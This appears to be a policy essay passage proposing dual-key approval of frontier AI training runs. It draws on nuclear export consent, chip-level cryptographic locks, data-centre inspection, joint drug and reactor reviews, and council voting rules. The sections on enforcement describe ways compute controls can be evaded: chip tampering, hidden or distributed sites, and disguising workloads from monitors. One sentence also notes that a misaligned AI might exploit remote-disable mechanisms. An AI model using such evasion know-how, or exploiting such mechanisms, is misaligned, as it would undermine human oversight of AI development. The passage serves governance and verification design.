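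The move from case-by-case to advance consent eased some friction, but allies did not get it on equal terms. Japan has broad consent and South Korea doesn't, although both have accepted the IAEA's stricter inspection rules, known as the Additional Protocol. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet received consent for two plants. The United Arab Emirates promised in 2009 to give up enrichment and reprocessing, and an American spokesman called its agreement "the gold standard". Vietnam's 2014 agreement contains no such binding promise.

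The inequality became more obvious in July 2026, when the United States announced a nuclear deal that would reportedly let American companies build an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. A day later, President Trump said the deal depended on Saudi recognition of Israel. The Korea Times' *[ED] US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) objected that Saudi Arabia had not adopted the Additional Protocol, which South Korea ratified in 2004.

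Some of these differences have reasons. Japan already had a reprocessing plant when the rules tightened, and American officials worry that enrichment could make it easier for South Korea, which faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, to build a bomb. But when one government both judges security risks and grants commercial or political favours, customers can't easily tell which explains a decision. The Emirates anticipated this and obtained a promise that they could seek new terms if the United States gave another country in the region a better deal. The drafters of an AI treaty will have to make equal treatment a legal rule.

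### How far the parallel goes

In all these cases, the second key belonged to a supplier's government, which had its own companies, allies and elections to think about. States gave the IAEA a similar power on paper. Its 1956 statute lets it approve the means of reprocessing in projects under its control, and even require states to deposit surplus plutonium with it. From 1978 to 1982, experts tried to agree on a scheme for international plutonium storage, but failed. Governments put up with bilateral consent partly because they needed the supplier in a way they did not need the IAEA.

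The nuclear controls also tracked physical material. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and it can't be copied the way model weights can. Computation leaves behind no comparable material to measure, and a file of model weights doesn't show which chips produced it. An AI consent right would therefore have to apply before and during training, when inspectors can still connect the run to particular machines.

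#### A consent clause for AI chips

A supplier could still put a similar clause in the export licence or sales contract for advanced AI chips. The buyer would promise not to use the chips in a training run above an agreed threshold without approval, not to resell or move them without consent, and to admit inspectors. A buyer that broke these promises would lose access to new chips and support. The supplier could also enforce the clause through technical licences on the chips.

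Section 123 covers nuclear exports, so it would not provide the legal basis. Kerr and Nikitin note that even nuclear-related dual-use items, which also have non-nuclear uses, need no section 123 agreement and fall under the Commerce Department's export controls. The department also controls AI chips, so it could start by attaching conditions to export licences, although a later administration could easily drop them. A statute would last longer and could require reports to Congress, as section 131 does.

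Suppose 300,000 of the State A firm's chips carry the clause and 200,000 come from a supplier that does not use it. If the reviewers refuse approval, the firm can still train on the 200,000 chips, but the run takes 250 days instead of 100. The clause would also lose force as the buyer's existing chips came to meet its needs, because chips, unlike reactors, don't need refuelling. For now, though, frontier firms keep wanting newer chips.

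A clause on American exports would also miss most of the world's frontier computing, which is in the United States, where domestic firms need no export licence. Other countries would see a rule that bound their firms but exempted American ones. A treaty could correct this by requiring every member that makes advanced chips, or the machines to produce them, to put the same clause in domestic sales.

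The clause would have to name the international body as the consenting authority. If the American government kept that decision, the body would only be advising the United States, and China could reasonably refuse to submit a file to it. Supplier states should also promise not to use export controls to block a run the body had approved. Otherwise, an approved firm could still need a third permission.

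By making that promise, the United States would give up a valuable bargaining tool of the kind its negotiators used with South Korea in 2026. It would probably want to keep the right to withhold chips for military reasons. If that exception were broad, other members would conclude that American officials still controlled the international key.

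## Enforcing two approvals in data centres and on chips

The State A firm already has its 500,000 chips, so a supplier's threat to withhold the next delivery may not stop a run the international body has refused. For now, only State A's laws and inspectors can keep the firm from using those chips. Engineers have proposed chips that would not start a large training run until both authorities had digitally signed it, but nobody appears to have built them.

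### Methods that work now

State A could make the international body's approval a condition of its own permit. A firm that trained without that approval would then be breaking State A's law, and a court there could order it to stop. Without such a law, the firm could ignore the international body's refusal, because treaties usually bind governments rather than companies.

Cloud companies could enforce a two-approval law most easily. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested making access to large-scale computing conditional on compliance with safety policies. They wanted regulators to set the conditions and cloud companies to enforce them, because cloud companies have a financial reason to admit too many customers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 methods of control and rates this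 one "currently deployable", since providers already suspend accounts and record chip-hours. But a customer can divide a run among several providers, and a firm with its own data centre doesn't need a provider.

State A would therefore have to license large data centres, whoever owns them. The licence could require the operator to register every chip, report any that move and admit inspectors from both authorities. On-site inspectors and a registry of chip locations each appear in seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. Until they had seen both permits, inspectors could keep the cables that join the chips into one cluster disconnected and sealed. If the firm started training anyway, the operator could cut the power to the whole building from one point, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the last resort.

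It is harder to tell what the chips are computing. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether a monitor could recognise declared work from the electric current that chips draw. The monitor worked when its reference recordings covered every declared workload. When a recording was missing, it could raise constant false alarms or miss hidden training, so inspectors would have to supervise the recordings. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a frontier run.

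The US Congress is considering a limited form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers may attach to the annual defence bill, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify whether anyone has diverted them. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The bill lists periodic audits as one option, but Rehman objects that owners could prepare for a visit they expected. The chip industry's association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives told a congressman that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would not cover chips that stay in the United States, and a chip's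 location doesn't reveal what it is computing.

Penalties matter most where inspectors might miss a violation. Suppose a firm expects to earn $10 billion from an unapproved model and has an 80% chance of getting caught. If it could keep the model even when caught, a fine would have to exceed $12.5 billion to make the violation unprofitable. If State A could also stop the firm from using or selling the model, a fine of just over $2.5 billion would be enough.

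All these methods depend on State A's cooperation. If its government wants the run to go ahead, it can expel the inspectors. Other members would then know that something was wrong but could only retaliate, for instance by withholding chips.

### How two signatures could control a run

Multiparty cryptographic control would build part of the enforcement into the chips. It relies on digital signatures. Each authority has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The authority signs a document with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to verify who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. A training run would go through these steps:

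1. The firm describes the workload in a fixed format, including the training code, the chips, the dates and the maximum FLOP. Software turns the description into a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the description.
2. State A's regulator reviews the plan and, if it approves, signs the hash.
3. The international body does the same with its own key.
4. The firm loads the workload, the description and both signatures onto the cluster.
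5. A security processor attached to each chip verifies the signatures and compares the workload with the description.
6. The chips run the workload only if both signatures are valid and the workload matches.

The comparison in step 5 is the hard part. A valid signature proves that an authority approved a description, but not that the firm is running what it described. Each of the 500,000 chips also handles only a small part of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that operators label each workload as training or as use of a finished model, and specify where in memory the weights and data will be. Chips would also check one another's certificates to prevent the firm from mixing unmonitored chips into the cluster.

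*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that might enforce these approvals. It puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that all data and instructions must pass through. The processor attaches a receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts gives the total for the whole model, so the device could stop a run at the agreed limit. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases the chip's secret keys.

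A reviewer may also withdraw consent partway through a run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out that nobody can reliably send a stop signal to chips that are shielded and offline. Its design makes a chip stop unless it has recently received an operating licence. The chip generates a one-time number, the owner passes it to the authority, and the authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. Under dual-key approval, each licence would need both signatures. With weekly licences, the State A firm could perform up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP after a reviewer withdrew consent. Daily licences would cut this to 1.7 × 10^25, but a fault in the licensing system would then idle the chips much sooner.

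A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on some chips. Ansari thinks it could not do this economically for thousands of chips, and that it is enough if tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing a random sample of new devices. If inspectors test one in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a 99% chance if there are 5,000. Sampling therefore works well against a secret frontier run, which needs many chips, but poorly against theft, because one compromised device may be enough to extract a model.

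### From "votes" and "vetoes" to a feasibility rating

Sastry and colleagues described multiparty control in February 2024 as a speculative measure for extreme situations. They imagined regulators, auditors or an international body sharing a "start switch" through digital "votes" and "vetoes", and cited the coded locks on nuclear weapons as a precedent. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues added that a licence might need signatures from all or a majority of a chosen set of governments, and that chips could require a signature for one specific run. Belfield made multiparty control a late stage of a larger agreement, in which governments would first register advanced chips and audit their chain of owners.

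Ansari's April 2026 review is much less encouraging, rating multiparty control "speculative", the lowest of its four grades, and finding no prototype. Designers have not worked out how to manage the keys, who should choose the signatories, how much delay the signatures would add or what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Use after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
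| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | Shows whether the run has started |
| Cloud access control | Currently deployable | Keeps the firm off rented chips |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Shows who holds the chips |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Show roughly where the chips are |
| Compute metering on chips | Requires research and development | Measures the FLOP used |
| Off-switches in chips | Requires research and development | Stop chips that have no current licence |
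| Multiparty cryptographic control | Speculative | Prevents a start without both signatures |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that enough chips would have them four years after that. If work began in January 2027, the controls would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can insist on new features now because very few companies make advanced chips, but Ansari expects that advantage to erode sometime between about 2032 and 2036.

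A device added to existing chips might arrive sooner. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years and then retrofit it. AI tools may have shortened the design work since then, but somebody would still have to install the devices in millions of machines.

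Until locks on chips are ready, inspection is the fallback. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, and that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. A treaty should therefore require both approvals from the first day and have inspectors enforce them. Members could add the locks later, once independent teams had tried and failed to break them. A treaty that relied on the locks from the start would be unenforceable for at least five years.

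### All signatures or only some

Suppose the chips accept signatures from State A's regulator, State B's regulator and the international body. If all three must sign, any of them can stop a run, and a lost key stops every run. If any two signatures are enough, no signatory can block a run alone. But that would defeat dual-key approval, because State A and State B could permit a run that the international body had refused, and State B and the international body could permit a run in State A that its own regulator had refused.

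The chips should therefore always require the home regulator's signature and the international body's. The "k of n" rule, under which any k of n key-holders can sign, is still useful inside the international body. Suppose five offices share its key:

| Offices that must sign | Offices needed to block a run | Stolen keys needed to forge approval | Chance that enough offices can sign on a given day |
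|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 1 | 5 | 77% |
| Any 4 | 2 | 4 | 98% |
| Any 3 | 3 | 3 | 99.9% |

The last column assumes that each office's system works 95% of the time and that faults are independent. Requiring four signatures prevents most delays from technical faults, and a thief would still need four keys. It also takes away each office's individual veto. Aarne and Petrie expect powerful states to demand a veto, because otherwise a large majority could write rules that slowed down a single state's chips or models.

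If every office must sign a permit, the most cautious office decides whether a run may start. But if an update that tightens the rules on the chips also needs every office's signature, the most risk-tolerant office decides whether it takes effect. The treaty should therefore set the number of signatures required for permits separately from the number required for rule updates.

### Objections to locks on chips

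#### Power to disable computing

Whoever holds the keys could use them to shut down a rival's computers. Sastry and colleagues write that multiparty control could stop one actor from taking a dangerous step alone, but could also give everyone with a veto enormous power. They also warn that attackers or a misaligned AI system might exploit any mechanism that can disable chips remotely.

Petrie and colleagues would limit this power with a "baseline ruleset" that lets small clusters and workloads already approved as safe run without a licence. A refusal could then stop the State A firm's new model without switching off the older ones used in hospitals. But engineers could not reliably correct a mistake in the baseline once the chips were in use.

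Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state secretly removes the controls from its own chips and then refuses to sign licences for anyone else's. The agreement could let a majority extend existing licences, but the cheating state would keep its advantage. Partly for this reason, they think an agreement that only verifies what chips do would probably be more stable than one that locks them, since the other members could respond to cheating at once. That favours inspection even after locks become available, unless a violation could cause harm before anyone could react.

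#### Confidentiality of the workload

Signatories have to know enough about a run to judge it, but the details could help the firm's competitors. The signing itself need not reveal much, because a hash does not disclose the description it was made from, and a guarantee processor could confirm that a run stayed below its limit without giving the exact figure. Sastry and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the underlying data, but Ansari reports that these are still too inefficient to verify large training runs. In any case, reviewers need to read about the firm's security and containment before they sign, so cryptography can protect the secrets only after the review.

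#### Chips already sold

The State A firm's chips have no such locks, and neither do most others. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census, after which inspectors would monitor the old chips and manufacturers would refit some of them. The census would miss some chips, but a small hidden site could do little with them. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size would need almost 14 years to complete the State A run, though it could reach 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government that worked hard at concealment could hide a site with 100,000 chips,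 which could finish the State A run in about 500 days.

#### Scattered or smaller runs

Developers can also spread training over several sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, although it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips. Twenty such sites could together perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days if they lost no efficiency by working together.

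Tracking chips rather than buildings would help inspectors find all the parts of such a run. Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the connections between small groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but can't efficiently join a larger training run. Ansari doubts that this will work for long, since newer training methods need much less communication.

Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Aarne and Petrie reply that the largest developers benefit from them too, so the most capable models will still come from the largest clusters, and governments can use those models for defence. This is a good answer if the danger lies in having the world's best model, but it is much weaker for a model that can help someone design a pathogen, which remains dangerous after a better model exists. To control such models, members would have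 to keep lowering the compute threshold and inspecting smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable before the other controls do.

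## Building one dossier and reviewing it in parallel

The State A firm could compile one dossier of evidence for its home regulator and the international body to review at the same time. Drug and nuclear regulators already review some applications this way, and each regulator still makes its own decision.

### A common format

Drug companies used to rearrange the same evidence for each country. In 2000 regulators and industry groups from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on the common technical document, which has five modules. The State A dossier could follow the same plan:

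| Module | Drug application | State A dossier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forms and information for one country or region | Permits and insurance for State A; a compute declaration for the international body |
| 2 | Summaries of the evidence | The safety case |
| 3 | How the company makes the drug and controls its quality | The data centre, training code, data and security |
| 4 | Laboratory and animal studies | Tests of the firm's earlier models |
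| 5 | Studies in people | Capability forecasts, then checkpoint results once the run has started |

Regulators that share a dossier format may still require different evidence. Dossiers for joint reviews of cancer drugs have to meet each country's requirements, according to *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries*. Some regulators ask for so much manufacturing data that companies leave them out of joint applications, as Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025) report in *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*. The State A firm could not leave out either reviewer, so the treaty should list the evidence both need for the core questions, such as theft and loss of control, and confine each reviewer's extra demands to module 1.

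### Sharing the work but not the decision

Regulators can use one another's work to different degrees. In work-sharing, as Skerritt and colleagues define it, they assess different parts of a dossier at the same time and combine their reports. Under reliance, a regulator gives significant weight to another's assessment but makes its own decision. Under recognition, it accepts another regulator's decision because it considers that regulator's requirements good enough. In each case, the regulator that issues a permit remains responsible for it, but its staff may have examined only part of the evidence or none of it.

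Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland share work on new drugs through the Access Consortium. Each country handles modules 1 and 2 of the application itself. Usually a single regulator assesses each of the other modules, the partners review its report, and the company gets one combined list of questions. Each country then makes its own decision. By the end of 2023 the consortium had approved 60 new drugs this way.

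Companies filed these applications 68 to 93 days after filing in the United States, compared with 330 to 467 days for other drugs. Review times fell by only five days in Canada and 27 in Australia, but by 102 in Switzerland. Most of the gain came from earlier filing, and a treaty can achieve this by requiring the firm to file with both reviewers on the same day.

Britain's fastest route for recognising another regulator's drug approval takes 60 days, but it excludes first-in-class drugs. Frontier training runs are nearly always the first of their kind, and recognising State A's decision would leave only one independent approval. Both reviewers should examine all the evidence on the core questions themselves, because if they divide that work or rely on each other's findings, one reviewer's mistakes could pass to the other, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. They could still share the work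 of establishing simple facts, such as the number of chips.

### Project Orbis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started Project Orbis with Australia and Canada in 2019 so that several countries could review promising cancer drugs at the same time. Brazil, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland have since joined, according to FDA's *Project Orbis*.

The regulators hold regular calls and show one another their questions before sending them to the company. The company sends its answers to every regulator that has the application. FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each regulator conducts its own review on its own timetable, so FDA can approve a drug while the company is still answering another country's questions.

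FDA also uses a template called the Assessment Aid, which puts the company's evaluation of each section next to FDA's. This helps reviewers focus on disagreements, according to The Cancer Letter's *In a globe-spanning action, FDA and regulators in Australia, Canada jointly approve*. In an AI review, such a template would save time, but both reviewers would start from the firm's argument and could more easily overlook the same omission.

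How much of the work happens in parallel depends on when the company files. MHRA's *Project Orbis*, a guide from the British drug regulator, describes three types of application. In Type A, the company files with FDA and the foreign regulator within about a month of each other, and the regulators review the drug together. In Type B, it files abroad later, though the reviews may still overlap. In Type C, FDA shares its finished review with the foreign regulator. Type C is the most common, which means that much of the reviewing under Project Orbis happens in sequence.

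Of FDA's 244 cancer-drug approvals between May 2019 and November 2023, 81 went through Orbis, according to *Clinical benefit, reimbursement outcomes, and prices of FDA-approved cancer drugs* (Jenei, Gentilini and colleagues, 2024). Canada took part in 58 of the 81, Australia in 54 and Britain in 18. Companies can choose whether to join, and *Project Orbis Participation in the Context of Evolving U.S. Drug Pricing Policies* reports that participation declined noticeably between 2020 and 2025.

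Approval dates still differed by months. The median Canadian approval came 148 days after the FDA's, and the median British one 172 days after. Canada's gap grew from 49 days in 2020 to 235 in 2023. American patients did not have to wait for Canada, but under dual-key approval a run cannot start until the second regulator approves it. A 148-day gap would be longer than the State A firm's entire run.

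The Swiss experience is more encouraging. *Effect of Project Orbis participation by the Swiss regulator on submission gaps* (Zosso-Pavic et al., 2024) compared 31 Orbis applications with 41 others. Companies filed the Orbis applications in Switzerland a median of 33 days after filing with the FDA, compared with 168 days for the others. The Swiss review took 235.5 days for Orbis applications and 314 for the others. Orbis selects promising drugs, which may explain some of the difference in speed.

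The Swiss and American regulators reached the same decision on 21 of 26 Orbis applications (81%) and 31 of 41 others (76%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. The regulators could discuss the Orbis applications throughout the review, but they still disagreed on about one in five. Most of the disagreements concerned new uses for existing drugs.

### Joint reviews of small reactors

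The American and Canadian nuclear regulators, the NRC and the CNSC, have reviewed small reactor designs together since 2019. *United States and Canada Cooperation on SMR Design Reviews* (Eaton, Naraine and colleagues) records 11 work plans, six designs and eight joint reports. The two regulators audit documents together and send companies joint questions. The Canadians saved months of work on one type of fuel by using earlier American reviews. Britain joined in 2024. Each regulator still makes its own licensing decisions.

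Some joint reports took more than a year. X-energy submitted a paper on its reactor's pressure vessel in July 2020, and the regulators published a 23-page response in August 2021, according to Nuclear News' *CNSC, NRC complete joint report on the Xe-100 SMR* (2021). A report on building Westinghouse's eVinci reactor in a factory took from April 2024 to December 2025, according to NRC's *Collaborative Projects*. Neither report was a licensing decision, and the regulators may not have been in a hurry. Still, AI reviewers who want to finish within three months should settle recurring technical questions before anyone applies. The NRC and CNSC did this for a type of coated fuel particle by agreeing on what evidence would help support its use in any reactor.

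The final decisions also came at different times. Canada licensed the construction of a BWRX-300 reactor in April 2025. In June 2026, NRC staff recommended a construction permit for one in Tennessee, according to Nuclear News' *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026). Much of that gap arose because the American utility did not apply until May 2025. Each country was deciding on its own plant, so neither had to wait for the other.

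The regulators treat each joint working group as a single technical staff. This speeds up the work but makes an independent second opinion unlikely. The ultimate goal in CNSC's *Charter* (2022) for the BWRX-300 is joint safety reviews, or acceptance of the other regulator's technical conclusions. An AI treaty should copy the joint questions and audits but keep two separate teams of assessors.

### Joint tests by AI institutes

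Government AI institutes have tested finished models together, but no published exercise has covered a plan for a training run. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In November 2024 an international network of institutes completed its first joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. The network ran further exercises in 2025 on AI agents and on how models behave in ten languages. The British institute reached an agreement with Australia in 2026.

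The institutes could easily share test questions, methods and scores for Llama because Meta had already published its weights. With closed models, companies controlled the weights, training code and data, and decided how much access to give. The institutes also had no power to refuse a release. Belfield does not list China among the network's founding members, so these exercises offer little guidance on sharing secrets with a rival.

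### A timetable for the State A run

The State A firm and its two reviewers could work through these steps:

1. **Before filing:** The firm meets both reviewers while it is still installing its chips. They agree on the tests, the format and who may see which documents.
2. **Days 1–15:** The reviewers check together that the dossier is complete and send the firm one list of gaps.
3. **Days 16–75:** Each reviewer assesses the dossier separately. Both can see every question on the core and every answer.
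4. **Day 75:** Each reviewer submits a signed opinion before seeing the other's.
5. **Days 76–90:** The reviewers compare opinions and try to resolve their differences.
6. **Day 90:** Each issues its own decision, with reasons.

If the reviewers worked one after the other, each taking 15 days to check the dossier and 60 to assess it, the firm would wait 2 × (15 + 60) = 150 days. The parallel review takes 15 + 60 + 15 = 90 days, assuming the firm answers questions promptly. If all the firm's chips would otherwise stand idle, saving 60 days is worth about $1.4 billion at $24 million a day. The saving is smaller if the firm applies before it has finished installing the chips.

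Parallel review takes more regulator time than sequential review. It occupies two regulators for 90 days each, or 180 regulator-days, whereas sequential review occupies one regulator at a time for a total of 150. The international body would also spend time on applications that State A was about to refuse. But sequential review would make blind first opinions much harder to arrange.

The reviewers should exchange questions and answers freely during the assessment but keep their evaluations to themselves until day 75 so that their opinions stay blind. Each reviewer mostly learns from the other's questions what to worry about, and may then find a danger it would have missed. Sharing a draft conclusion is riskier because it can reassure the other reviewer that there is nothing to find.

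In the last 15 days of the review, the reviewers should separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about how much risk to accept. They can often settle the factual ones by repeating a measurement or asking the firm. The treaty should not require them to agree on how much risk to accept, because the reviewer with fewer staff would probably give way.

### Keeping secrets from rival reviewers

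The drug and reactor regulators had an easier task than an international AI body would. Under Orbis, the company signs a letter authorising FDA to share its data with each partner, and it usually wants to sell its drug in those countries. In *International Collaboration*, Vary (2026), a Canadian nuclear official, advises regulators to form a focused group with common interests and objectives, but the international AI body would include officials from State A's rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information.

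The firm's training code might save a competitor months of research. Details of its training data could help a competitor assemble a similar collection, and the data may include personal information. The security plan would show a thief which defences to overcome. The treaty could limit access in four main ways:

| Method | What it withholds from the international reviewer | Can the reviewer still judge the case? |
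|---|---|---|
| Reading room at the firm's site | Copies of the files, and usually outside help | Yes, if the room has tools to search and run the code |
| Cleared staff | Nothing from the cleared team, but the evidence from everyone else at the international body | Yes, if the body trusts its team |
| Tiered files | The most sensitive documents, except from a few named readers | Yes, if the reviewer can challenge how the firm has classified a file |
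| Summaries certified by the home regulator | All the underlying evidence | No; the reviewer can check only whether the summary is consistent |

A reading room works well for a security plan, which an expert can study in a few days. Training code is harder because reviewers need to search it and see what it does. British specialists with security clearance met a similar difficulty when they examined the source code of the Chinese company Huawei at a centre in Banbury, England. In 2018 the centre's oversight board could give only limited assurance, partly because the specialists could not confirm that the code they had read matched the code running in Huawei's equipment. AI inspectors could check for a match by comparing hashes of the code in the reading room and the code on the cluster. Reviewers could still remember a clever training method after leaving the room.

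Restricting access to cleared staff reduces the number of people who could leak a secret. If each reader had an independent 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten readers and 63% with 100. Deciding who grants the clearance is difficult. States may object to individual IAEA inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. An AI treaty should limit how many objections State A may make, so that it can't keep rejecting people until only compliant ones remain.

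With tiered files, the council could see the planned compute and the stopping rules, all the assessors could read the safety case, and only the cleared team could read the code and the security plan. The firm would have an incentive to put embarrassing documents in the most restricted tier, so an independent officer should decide disputes over classification. If the firm still withholds evidence for a claim, both reviewers should treat that claim as unproven.

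Certified summaries would protect secrets best, but they would leave the international body dependent on the regulator it is supposed to check. They are adequate for questions on which only State A has a vote, such as the firm's insurance. For the core questions, a tiered dossier is probably best, with a small cleared team reading the most sensitive files at the firm's site. The team could report its findings to the council without the details, but council members would have to trust the team, and some rivals may refuse.

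Some tests can limit how much the developer and the evaluator have to reveal to each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes confidential computing, which lets them run agreed code on a private model and private tests so that each learns only the result. The board warns that some states could probably defeat this protection. It also suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. Reviewers could test checkpoints in one, but moving a checkpoint there would create another copy of the weights to protect.

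The treaty should also borrow a rule from the reactor reviews. Eaton and colleagues explain that a company must give all the regulators in a joint review any document that one of them relies on for a licensing decision, even if it contains trade secrets. Under the same rule, State A's regulator could not base its approval on a security plan that the international team could not examine. If State A's intelligence service refused to show its part of the plan, both reviewers would have to judge the defences by the results of practice attacks.

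## Choosing between required approval and a right to object

After the parallel review, the international body has to decide based on its assessors' findings. If a council of states makes the decision, the treaty has to settle which side needs to win the vote. Under affirmative approval, the run cannot start until the council approves it, so State A has to find the votes for its firm's run. Under objection-only review, the run may start unless the council refuses it, so the opponents have to find the votes. Abstentions and absences therefore help the opponents under affirmative approval and State A under objection-only review.

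### Counting votes in a council of 15

Suppose the council has 15 members and the treaty sets the threshold for a decision at two thirds of all members, whether or not they vote. If a run needs the council's approval, 10 members must vote yes, so any six can block it by voting no, abstaining or staying away. If a run can proceed unless the council refuses it, 10 members must object, so any six can let it proceed by not objecting.

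The last column shows what happens if eight members favour the run, four oppose it and three abstain.

| Rule | Votes needed | Smallest group that can prevent this | Result of an 8–4–3 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two thirds | 10 yes | 6 | The run may not start |
| Refusal by two thirds | 10 no | 6 | The run may start |
| Approval by a majority | 8 yes | 8 | The run may start |
| Refusal by a majority | 8 no | 8 | The run may start |
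| Unanimous approval | 15 yes | 1 | The run may not start |
| Veto by any single member | 1 no | 15 | The run may not start |

The two-thirds rules give the same result whenever one side has 10 votes. They differ only when the council is divided or not very interested, so drafters are choosing whether a run should go ahead in those cases.

A single member can stop a run under either of the last two rules, but unanimous approval also requires every member to vote. If each member has an independent 95% chance of voting on time, a run that nobody opposes has only a 46% chance of approval. When a veto requires an objection, absence doesn't block a run, but the member most hostile to State A can still stop every run.

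How the treaty counts votes can matter as much as the majority it requires. If it counts only members who vote, the eight supporters in the example are two thirds of 12, and the council approves a run that it would otherwise have blocked. If State A may not vote on its own firm and the treaty still requires 10 votes, five of the other 14 members are enough to block an approval or to prevent a refusal.

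### Inspections under two arms control treaties

Negotiators of the nuclear test ban treaty called the two designs "red light" and "green light". An inspection goes ahead under a red-light rule unless the council stops it, while a green-light rule requires a vote in favour first.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site where it suspects another member of a violation. The Convention uses a "red light" procedure, meaning the inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, and the council must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. The requesting state and the state facing inspection take no part in the decision.

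The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) requires approval for an inspection. At least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote for it within 96 hours of the request, so 22 members can block it by not voting. If 25 members supported an inspection, 15 opposed it and 11 abstained, it would not take place. The same inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons rule, because 39 members of a council that size would have to vote to stop it.

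The 30-vote threshold was a compromise between the United States and China. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that the United States wanted inspectors to arrive before aftershocks and short-lived radioactive gases disappeared. China worried about espionage and feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the council. China wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, while the chair's draft required a simple majority, or 26. To make up for the delay of requiring approval, the treaty requires inspectors to arrive within six days of the request.

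A government's preference may depend on whether it expects to inspect others or to be inspected. In 1984 the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for chemical weapons. According to UNIDIR, it retreated after the Soviet Union accepted the idea, and in 1991 it proposed a much weaker procedure. Governments with frontier AI firms will probably favour objection-only review because their own firms' training runs would be reviewed, while governments without such firms will probably favour required approval.

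Copying the chemical weapons rule into an AI treaty would reverse its effect. The rule makes inspections hard to stop, which favours safety because inspections help uncover dangers. In an AI treaty, it would make training runs hard to stop, which would favour the developer even though the run itself may create the danger.

Neither voting rule has had a real test. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes after the chemical attack in Douma. The test ban treaty has not entered into force, and the organisation described in NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* exists to prepare for its inspections.

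### Drug trials and drug sales

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a drug, but the FDA has only a right to object to testing it on people. Under the federal regulations published online in the eCFR, a company may begin a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The grounds for a clinical hold on an early trial include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified investigators and too little information to assess the risks. Without that last ground, a company could benefit from submitting too little information and waiting out the 30 days.

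A hold reverses the default, so the trial may not proceed until the FDA gives permission. The agency can impose a hold by telephone and must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company has corrected the problem and submitted a complete response, the agency is supposed to answer within 30 days, but the trial still may not proceed if the answer is late. Certain emergency trials, in which patients cannot give informed consent, need written permission from the start.

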